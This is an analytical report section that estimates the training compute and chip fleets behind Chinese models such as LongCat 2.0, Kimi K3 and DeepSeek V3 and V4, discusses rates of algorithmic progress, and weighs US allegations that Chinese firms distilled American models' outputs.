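Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, disclosed nearly as much about LongCat 2.0. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times DeepSeek-V3's compute. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) says the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion with the difficulty of the input. Those extremes would give 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistakenly using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 times the correct figure.

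Meituan trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name them but disclosed that they had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham concluded that the chips were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or something similar, since Huawei's newer chips have more than 100 gigabytes. They assumed 30% utilization, which Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and allowed for time lost to failures and restarts. They estimated that the training took 1.7 million chip-days, or a little over a month on 50,000 chips.

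The estimate is quite uncertain because published peak speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham considered productive shares of elapsed time from 40% to 75%. Combining the extremes gives 1.3 to 3.5 million chip-days, or 26 to 69 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan's model card gives the total only as "millions of accelerator-hours", while the estimate corresponds to 41 million. Even at 400 trillion operations per second and perfect utilization, the run would have taken 7 million accelerator-hours, so Meituan's phrase must mean tens of millions unless its chips were much faster than a 910B.

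Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained Kimi K3 on, so every estimate of the model's training compute uses a token count from another model. The other input, the number of active parameters, is well supported. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion in total. An outside programmer rebuilt the architecture from the report in a code repository, also called *Kimi K3*, and counted 104.108 billion, compared with 104.2 billion in Moonshot's detailed table.

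| Assumed training tokens | Basis | K3's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Moonshot's own Kimi K2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 35 trillion | LongCat 2.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 70 trillion | Twice LongCat 2.0 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

Doubling the training tokens doubles the compute estimate. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used LongCat's 35 trillion tokens and got 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 10% more than the formula gives. The first row's estimate is probably too low because it uses the token count from *Kimi K2* (2025), and two other Chinese developers had moved to more than 30 trillion tokens by 2026. A reasonable estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of two.

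Despite that uncertainty, K3's training probably fell short of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI. Reaching it would have taken 160 trillion tokens, and nothing suggests that Moonshot used that many. It is harder to tell whether K3 reached the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have taken 16 trillion tokens.

### From FLOP to chips

Rearranging the utilization formula gives the number of chips:

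chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

An H800 at 30% utilization does about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. On the 35-trillion-token assumption, K3's pre-training would have taken about 850,000 H800-days. Nothing in the weights shows how Moonshot divided those between chips and days:

| Length of run | H800s needed, 35 trillion tokens | H800s needed, 70 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28,400 | 56,800 |
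| 90 days | 9,500 | 18,900 |
| 180 days | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| 365 days | 2,300 | 4,700 |

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have done the same arithmetic in about 14 months, so training compute alone doesn't rule out a small fleet.

Competition makes the longest runs unlikely, since a model that takes a year to train may be out of date by the time it is released. DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days to train and LongCat 2.0 perhaps a month. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days. Moonshot would have needed about 28,000 H800s, or their equivalent, to pre-train K3 in one month, or about 5,000 to do it in five and a half months.

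The number of chips depends as much on their type as on the length of the run. Moonshot has not named the chips it used for K3, but Tom's Hardware inferred from the company's disclosures that they were export-grade Nvidia chips and chips from a second, unnamed vendor. A 90-day run that needs 9,500 H800s would need about 63,000 H20s at the same utilization, because the H20 has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, whose estimate of K3's compute is somewhat higher, calculated that a 90-day run would take about 27,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and a 30-day run about 81,000. With 50,000 of them, the run would take 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 depending on utilization and failures. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory complete the run in about five days.

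Errors in the inputs compound quickly. K3 would have needed 2,700 H800s if it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens at 35% utilization over 120 days, but 57,000 if it was trained on 70 trillion tokens at 15% utilization over 60 days. All of these inputs are defensible, yet the two answers differ by a factor of 21. Most of that difference comes from the token count and the length of the run, which Moonshot could settle by publishing both figures.

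### From one run to the whole fleet

A developer needs chips for much more than the final run, so the next step is to divide by final runs' share of its compute. The best-studied case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, plus an annual charge of $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would put research compute at $2 billion in 2024 and total R&D compute at $5 billion.

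Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs cost. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the chips than about the FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona, so it multiplied 40,000–100,000 H100s by the length of the run and by $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it converted a range of FLOP into dollars. The total came to 9.6% of R&D compute. The guess about research spending affects this share only modestly, since it would still be about 8% if OpenAI was writing that spending off over three years.

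The corresponding shares for Z.ai and MiniMax, 12.3% and 22.6%, are also well below half. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training compute went into one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that model's cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is probably too low because the total still includes research on those models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that a final run may be a fifth or less of a program's total compute, which roughly fits all three companies.

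Companies that follow the leaders might have a higher share, because they can copy what worked and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. A developer that imitates very efficiently would have a smaller fleet than the usual ratio implies.

These shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Research chips sit idle more often, between experiments or after failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the better measure for estimating the size of a fleet because it includes idle chips.

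For a year's work, the calculation is

average fleet = chip-days of final runs ÷ (final-run share of R&D × R&D share of fleet × 365)

K3's 850,000 H800-days imply that Moonshot's fleet averaged about 23,000 H800s over a year if final runs use a fifth of R&D compute and R&D uses half of the fleet, as at OpenAI in 2025. If final runs use a tenth of R&D compute, the average was about 47,000. The calculation treats K3 as Moonshot's only final run of the year, although Moonshot also released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and leaving out runs makes the estimate too low. An average also understates the latest fleet at a company that is growing quickly.

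OpenAI's disclosures of electrical power show how much this step matters. Its capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts during 2024, averaging about 0.4. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and building power, so 0.4 gigawatts could run about 290,000 of them. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, training GPT-4.5 took about 7.7 million H100-days, equal to 21,000 chips running all year. Treating that run as all of OpenAI's compute would have underestimated the total by a factor of about 14.

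### The "$6 million" reading of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the price of developing the model, or even as a sign of how little hardware DeepSeek had.

The figure is credible as the cost of a final run. The hours match the arithmetic at an ordinary utilization, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek hid a larger run. But if final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its R&D compute, as at the three companies above, the compute for the whole program would have cost $25–58 million at the same rental price. That estimate excludes salaries, any other final runs that year, and probably the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, which it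 used to teach V3 in post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are far too few to have trained the R1 model as well.

Comparisons with American models often mixed different kinds of cost. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a ratio of about 18. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training took 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, the final run would have cost $14–70 million, or 2.5 to 13 times as much as V3's. DeepSeek spent less, and better algorithms may explain part of the gap, but the gap is smaller in a like-for-like comparison.

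The published training cost is least useful for estimating how many chips DeepSeek had. It covers two months' rent, which is a small part of a chip's purchase price. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s in the cluster would have cost $61 million to buy, eleven times the published cost. Spread over a year, the run's 2.788 million chip-hours would keep only 318 chips busy, less than a sixth of the cluster DeepSeek said it used. DeepSeek also did not state in its report that those 2,048 were all the chips it had. By July 2026, it had about 16,000 Huawei chips alone, according to a leaked transcript that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham examined.

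## How much do better algorithms lower the compute behind a given score?

Researchers express differences in efficiency, like the one between DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, as a multiplier on compute. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score for which the old method needed 3 × 10²⁴, it is three times as efficient, and

effective compute = efficiency × physical compute

A model's score is evidence of its effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by its training efficiency. No developer publishes that efficiency, so outsiders usually substitute the field's average rate of improvement. They start from an older model with the same score and known compute, and assume that the compute needed for that score has since fallen by a factor *g* each year. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, though it also includes better training data.

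### How researchers measure it

Some researchers fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this with the capability scale described earlier, in which *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With the average *k* of 0.168, this gives

*g* = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a *g* of 4, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. With statistical error included, *g* ranges from 1 to 50.

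*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a similar equation to 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but allowed each major developer its own efficiency. The efficiency shared by all developers rose 7.5-fold between models released in the year to September 2023 and those released from July 2024 to March 2025. The midpoints of those periods are just under 20 months apart, so *g* is roughly 3.5.

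A more direct method is to pick a score, find the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and fit a line to the decline. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. Across score levels, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of 57. The individual lines are very noisy, with factors from 2 to 30,000 a year, because each is fitted to only two to eight models. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, a drop too large to come from one week's improvement in training methods. Still, leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the weighted average only to 44 and didn't change the median.

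Researchers can measure the gain from an innovation by experiment, without guessing other companies' compute. In an ablation, they train a model with and without the innovation and compare the compute needed to reach the same error. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on small models and found a total gain of less than tenfold. The innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7.

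Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, with one design and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so multiplying the two separate gains to get 44-fold is again misleading.

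*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The fall was about 3-fold a year after restricting the data to open models, to control for competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware. Prices are only indirect evidence of training compute. A small model that matches a large one is cheaper to train and to run, but better serving software lowers the price without changing the training compute.

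| Estimate | *g* | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | Pre-training, small experiments, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | not given | Pre-training, extrapolated from small experiments, 2012–2023 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | not given | Cost of running open models |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5 | not given | Models without reasoning training, 2022–2025 |
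| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Leading models, excluding known distilled ones |
| Scher | 16 (median) | 2–200 (around an overall guess of 20) | Finished models, 2023–2025 |

Ho (2026) reviewed this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guessed that *g* is about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who can see one company's internal results, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

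### Why the estimates disagree

Some innovations help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer and a better balance between parameters and training tokens account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help more as compute grows, so some of the apparently steady yearly improvement in methods may come from developers using more compute.

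The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models that grow along with the industry's compute become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. An outsider comparing a 2026 model with a 2024 model is comparing two Transformers, so historical rates that include the switch from LSTMs are too high for that comparison. But the evidence comes from very small models, and Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

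Estimates also differ because ablations that keep the data fixed miss the gains from better data, while fits to benchmark scores include them. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers gained more from cleaner and better-chosen text than from new architectures. Patel and Han found support for this in small-scale experiments, but they suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they have room to absorb poor text. Fits to benchmark scores also include the effect of tuning to the benchmarks, which raises *g* without making models more capable in general.

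Post-training widens the gap. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about tenfold in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Pre-training experiments exclude this gain. Scher includes the resulting higher scores, using each reasoning model's longest and most expensive answers, but mostly counts only pre-training compute. Part of that high *g* therefore comes from uncounted compute.

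Estimating a developer's compute from an old score requires the rate Scher calls catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to repeat an achievement falls. This rate is probably higher than the rate at which the leaders would advance if their compute stayed fixed, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leaders' outputs. An experimental *g* of about 2 is therefore too low for this purpose, even if it measures progress in pre-training well.

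### Correcting for a model's date

If a new model matches the score of one released *t* years earlier, then

new compute = old compute / *g*^*t*

After two years the correction is 1/*g*². Take GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model that matches it two years later:

| *g* | Old compute divided by | Implied compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.5 | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
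| 6 | 36 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 16 | 256 | 8.2 × 10²² |
| 57 | 3,249 | 6.5 × 10²¹ |

Raising *g* from 3 to 16 lowers the answer by a factor of 28. The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that a model with one billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens, could match GPT-4 by March 2025.

The disagreement about *g* matters much less over short periods. Over seven months, the average delay between US and Chinese models, a *g* of 3 gives a correction of 1.9 and a *g* of 16 gives 5.0, so the answers differ by a factor of only 2.6. An outsider can improve an estimate more by finding a recent reference model than by refining *g*.

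Comparing two models from one company removes differences between developers, but the results still vary widely. Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, and the versions without post-training scored about the same. That reduction in compute corresponds to a *g* of 40. DeepSeek's gain in ECI from R1 to V3.2, with almost the same training compute, corresponds to a *g* of about 7.

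### Are Chinese developers ahead of the average or behind it?

An average rate can be wrong for a developer that is more or less efficient than average. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that China's best developers needed twice as much compute to match the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker. He thought they might need twice as much again because they got less out of their data, or four times as much in total. If that were still true, an outsider who assumed that one of these Chinese developers was as efficient as the best foreign ones would underestimate its compute by a factor of four.

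The statistical evidence neither confirms nor refutes this. In the full sample used by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Their coefficients show no clear national pattern. Among Chinese developers, they put Alibaba's Qwen team at about 7 times the efficiency of small developers and 01.AI at 23 times. Among American ones, they put Meta at about 5 times, Google at 6 and Microsoft at 60.

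Among the larger models from major developers, DeepSeek was level with Google and about seven times as efficient as Meta. OpenAI was about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, the same ratio Liang gave, but that difference is within the margin of error. The figures for OpenAI's compute are also doubtful. The study assumes about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly 15 times what Epoch AI's estimate of chips and training time would produce at 40% utilization.

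Individual models also vary too much for a company average to be of much use. After accounting for date, developer and compute, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Their data ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models.

Newer models suggest that the leading Chinese developers have overtaken the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 ECI points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Its lower score explains a factor of 1.6 of that difference, and the five and a half months between the releases explain a factor of 1.7 if *g* is 3, or 3.6 if *g* is 16. That leaves Moonshot two to four times as efficient as OpenAI. However, Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-5's compute as speculative, and part of any Chinese advantage may come from distillation.

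The technical changes since 2024 explain some of the improvement, but they affect different parts of the estimate:

- **Sparse experts.** Gundlach and colleagues use a twofold gain for mixtures of experts, based on earlier studies. Chinese developers have gone further since then. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note.
- **Sparse attention.** The model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. At its maximum input length, V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, needs 10% of V3.2's computation, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. The saving in ordinary pre-training is far smaller. Comparisons between tokens took only about 11% of DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic at 4,096 tokens, so removing them completely would have saved no more than that.
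- **Low-precision training.** Using 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the FLOP count. It lets a chip do more operations per second and halves the memory needed for each number compared with 16 bits. The developer needs fewer chips for the same training compute, provided that the chips support the format. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that Huawei's Ascend 950 series supports 8-bit floating-point numbers and the older 910C does not.

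Liang's fourfold penalty is therefore a poor correction for DeepSeek or Moonshot in 2026. It may still hold for weaker Chinese developers, but they rarely publish enough to check.

### V4-Flash-0731: a higher score without new pre-training

On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek replaced the April preview of V4-Flash with V4-Flash-0731. The architecture and size stayed the same, at 284 billion parameters with 13 billion active, according to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. DeepSeek says the new version beats the much larger V4-Pro Preview on several agent and coding tests, and attributes the improvement to additional post-training.

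One of these is Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card, lists 61.8 for the Flash preview, 72.1 for the Pro preview and 82.7 for the new Flash. DeepSeek measured the agent scores with its own test software, so they may overstate its models' performance.

DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash on more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro took at least three times as much. An outsider who estimated pre-training compute from Terminal-Bench scores could be badly wrong, as a rough calculation shows. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.79 on MMLU-Pro. If the same relationship held for Terminal-Bench, the two previews' scores would imply that Pro had 3.9 times Flash's compute, which is consistent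 with the true ratio. But the new Flash's score would imply that it had 24 times as much pre-training compute as the Flash preview, when both had the same amount.

The method can therefore work for models with similar post-training and fail completely when post-training changes. A compute estimate based on a current model's score has to include post-training, and DeepSeek has not published how much compute it used to post-train the new version. The true efficiency gain could be large, or DeepSeek could have used a lot of compute that the pre-training formula leaves out.

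Post-training can also use different chips from pre-training. Huawei's chips are more competitive at generating answers, the main work in reinforcement learning, than at pre-training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham judge that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly serve its users and handle much of its post-training. A jump in scores could therefore come from chips that an outsider had assumed were used only for serving.

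### Efficiency as evidence of compute

Developers find better methods through experiments, which need chips. An unusually efficient model may therefore be a sign that its developer has many chips for research, even if the model's own training run was small. A developer with few chips would struggle to tell which ideas are worth using, because ideas need to be tested at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

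But developers can use methods that others paid to discover. DeepSeek publishes its attention designs and its reinforcement-learning algorithm, and any competitor can copy them. Secrecy protects a method only temporarily. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one leading company makes an advance and others reverse-engineer it. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less training compute.

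Developers that copy methods still need to run experiments, as the R&D spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. Ho also argues that large developers copy small ones, so the spread of methods probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

An outsider should therefore count efficiency as evidence of a developer's own research compute only if published methods can't explain it. A new attention design at DeepSeek suggests that DeepSeek ran many experiments, but the same design is much weaker evidence of experiments at a company that adopts it a year later. The share of R&D compute used for final training runs varied by a factor of about two among OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, so treating a developer as an inventor rather than an imitator might roughly double the estimate of its research fleet.

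## How much does training on a foreign model's outputs distort the estimate?

Besides copying published methods, a developer can send questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation, with the rival's model as the teacher and the developer's own model as the student. The student's score then partly reflects compute that the teacher's developer used, so an outsider who ignores distillation will overestimate the student's own compute. The size of the error depends on what the student learned from the teacher and how much compute it would have needed to learn the same things without one.

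### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest form, the company sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and works much like pre-training on a small, carefully chosen set of text. If the company runs the teacher on its own chips, it can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the text alone. A company that only buys access to a rival's model usually gets just the text.

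A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning traces, its written working, than from its final answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which the student learns almost nothing. The trace shows how the teacher divided up the problem, which approaches it dropped and how it checked the result.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Tasks such as business analysis need a judge because a program can't check them as it can a sum or a piece of code. The teacher can score each attempt against a list of criteria, but the student's developer must still generate all the attempts on its own chips.

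A student model can save compute because its teacher's developer has already done the search for correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. On average, it must generate a million tokens to find one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher that can solve the problem needs only 10,000 tokens to produce one. The teacher's developer has also already run the experiments that showed which tasks and grading methods work.

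A model may be unable to learn some skills without a teacher model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarizes research in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on the first try, but the original models did as well or better when allowed many attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, while distillation can add new reasoning abilities. If so, a developer without a teacher would need a stronger pre-trained model and much more compute to reach the same score.

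*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) divides the computing cost of distillation into the teacher's work and the student's. With the usual formulas, this is roughly

cost = 2 × *N*_teacher × *D* + 6 × *N*_student × *D*

where *N* is active parameters and *D* is the number of distilled tokens. The teacher's part is the larger if it has more than three times the student's active parameters. When the teacher belongs to a foreign company, that part runs on the foreign company's chips, and only the second term uses the student's developer's own.

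### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers. The last column of the table below assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange.

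| Developer | Period or date of report | Exchanges | Alleged purpose | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 65 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | 17 billion |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 0.75 billion |
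| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces for agents and software engineering | 755 billion |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces | 115 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces | 61 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning up distilled outputs | 17 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, judging answers | 2 billion |

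The counts can't be used to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Those dates overlap with the period in the table. The September report also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax of running a resale service to collect them, but it gave no counts for either.

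Other American companies made similar complaints. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but it offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

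The US government made the charge in a White House memo in April, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On September 8, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the start-up StepFun of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024.

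None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. Alibaba had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, in June, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. China's Commerce Ministry, however, said in a statement about Kimi K3 that there was no evidence for the accusations and that many US companies distill Chinese models. CSET translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique commonly used worldwide, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

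### How much text is that?

At 5,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges reported in February come to 80 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of a 35-trillion-token pre-training corpus, the size Meituan reported for LongCat 2.0. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 2.2%. All the exchanges in the table together would be only 3%, and no single company had all of them.

The 5,000 figure is an assumption. Agents' requests can run to 100,000 tokens or more, but most of that is text resent from earlier steps, so each exchange contains far less new text. The number of exchanges is also uncertain. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected and attributed, which leaves out purchased transcripts and outputs from other companies' models. However, many of the exchanges produced grades or cleaned-up text, not new material to learn from.

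Training on this much text takes little compute. For a student model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, one pass over 80 billion tokens takes 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (80 × 10⁹), or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could complete that pass in about a day at 30% utilization.

Any large effect must therefore come from what the model learns from the data in post-training, where 80 billion tokens is a lot. The 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training would have covered training on about 28 billion tokens at the utilization of its pre-training run. Anthropic says its research found a significant gain in coding, reasoning and agentic skills from fewer exchanges than these companies took, but it does not quantify the gain. If that is right, the later exchanges probably added less than the first ones, and a campaign ten times larger would not necessarily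 distort an estimate ten times as much.

### What experiments show about the saving

Several experiments compare distilled models with models trained by reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a study of distillation in models with up to 14 billion parameters, states that reinforcement learning at this size usually gives worse results than distillation and costs substantially more. It does not test this comparison itself and leaves a dedicated study of reinforcement learning to later work.

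*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did compare the two, and its results point the other way. It trained small models on the same questions using distillation and reinforcement learning, and all but one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved more with reinforcement learning. But the distilled models saw only one teacher answer per question and went through the set once, while reinforcement learning has a model make repeated attempts. Distillation may still get a small model part of the way with little compute, with reinforcement learning then using more compute to improve it further.

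Distillation saves less compute when the student writes its own attempts during training. In one such method, on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token the student writes. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that this took about 16 hours on one H100, compared with about 14 for reinforcement learning. The teacher therefore saved no compute per run, and any saving would have to come from a better result.

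*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) explains why the two methods need such similar amounts of computing. Each update in either method takes two forward passes, in which a model processes text, and one backward pass to correct the weights. The researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which made each update take slightly more computing. But the student soon picked up the teacher's more concise reasoning, and after the early stage each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

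Using a teacher's outputs to grade the student saves even less compute. In *MENTOR* (2025), a teacher wrote reference solutions once, and a program then rewarded the student for attempts that resembled them. The reference solutions added little to the training compute, but the student had to generate attempts repeatedly, so the method took more compute than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is therefore the form of distillation most likely to save compute for the student's developer, while using the teacher as a grader saves very little. These experiments involve models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so their savings can't be applied to it as a multiplier. They also leave out the failed experiments that a follower avoids, which may be the largest saving.

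### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic made a more modest claim in February, writing that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither document measures how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The size of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, which is only indirect evidence of how much the data helped.

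Some details of the agencies' advisory are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Its list of the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 can't explain R1's performance in January 2025. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of taking significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its September report, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mainly at the older Opus models, and the only attempt it describes against Fable was by Z.ai, which gave up.

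The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The objection is fair when the figure is used as the cost of developing the model, but it does not affect the estimate of V3's training compute, because processing a token takes the same arithmetic whatever its source.

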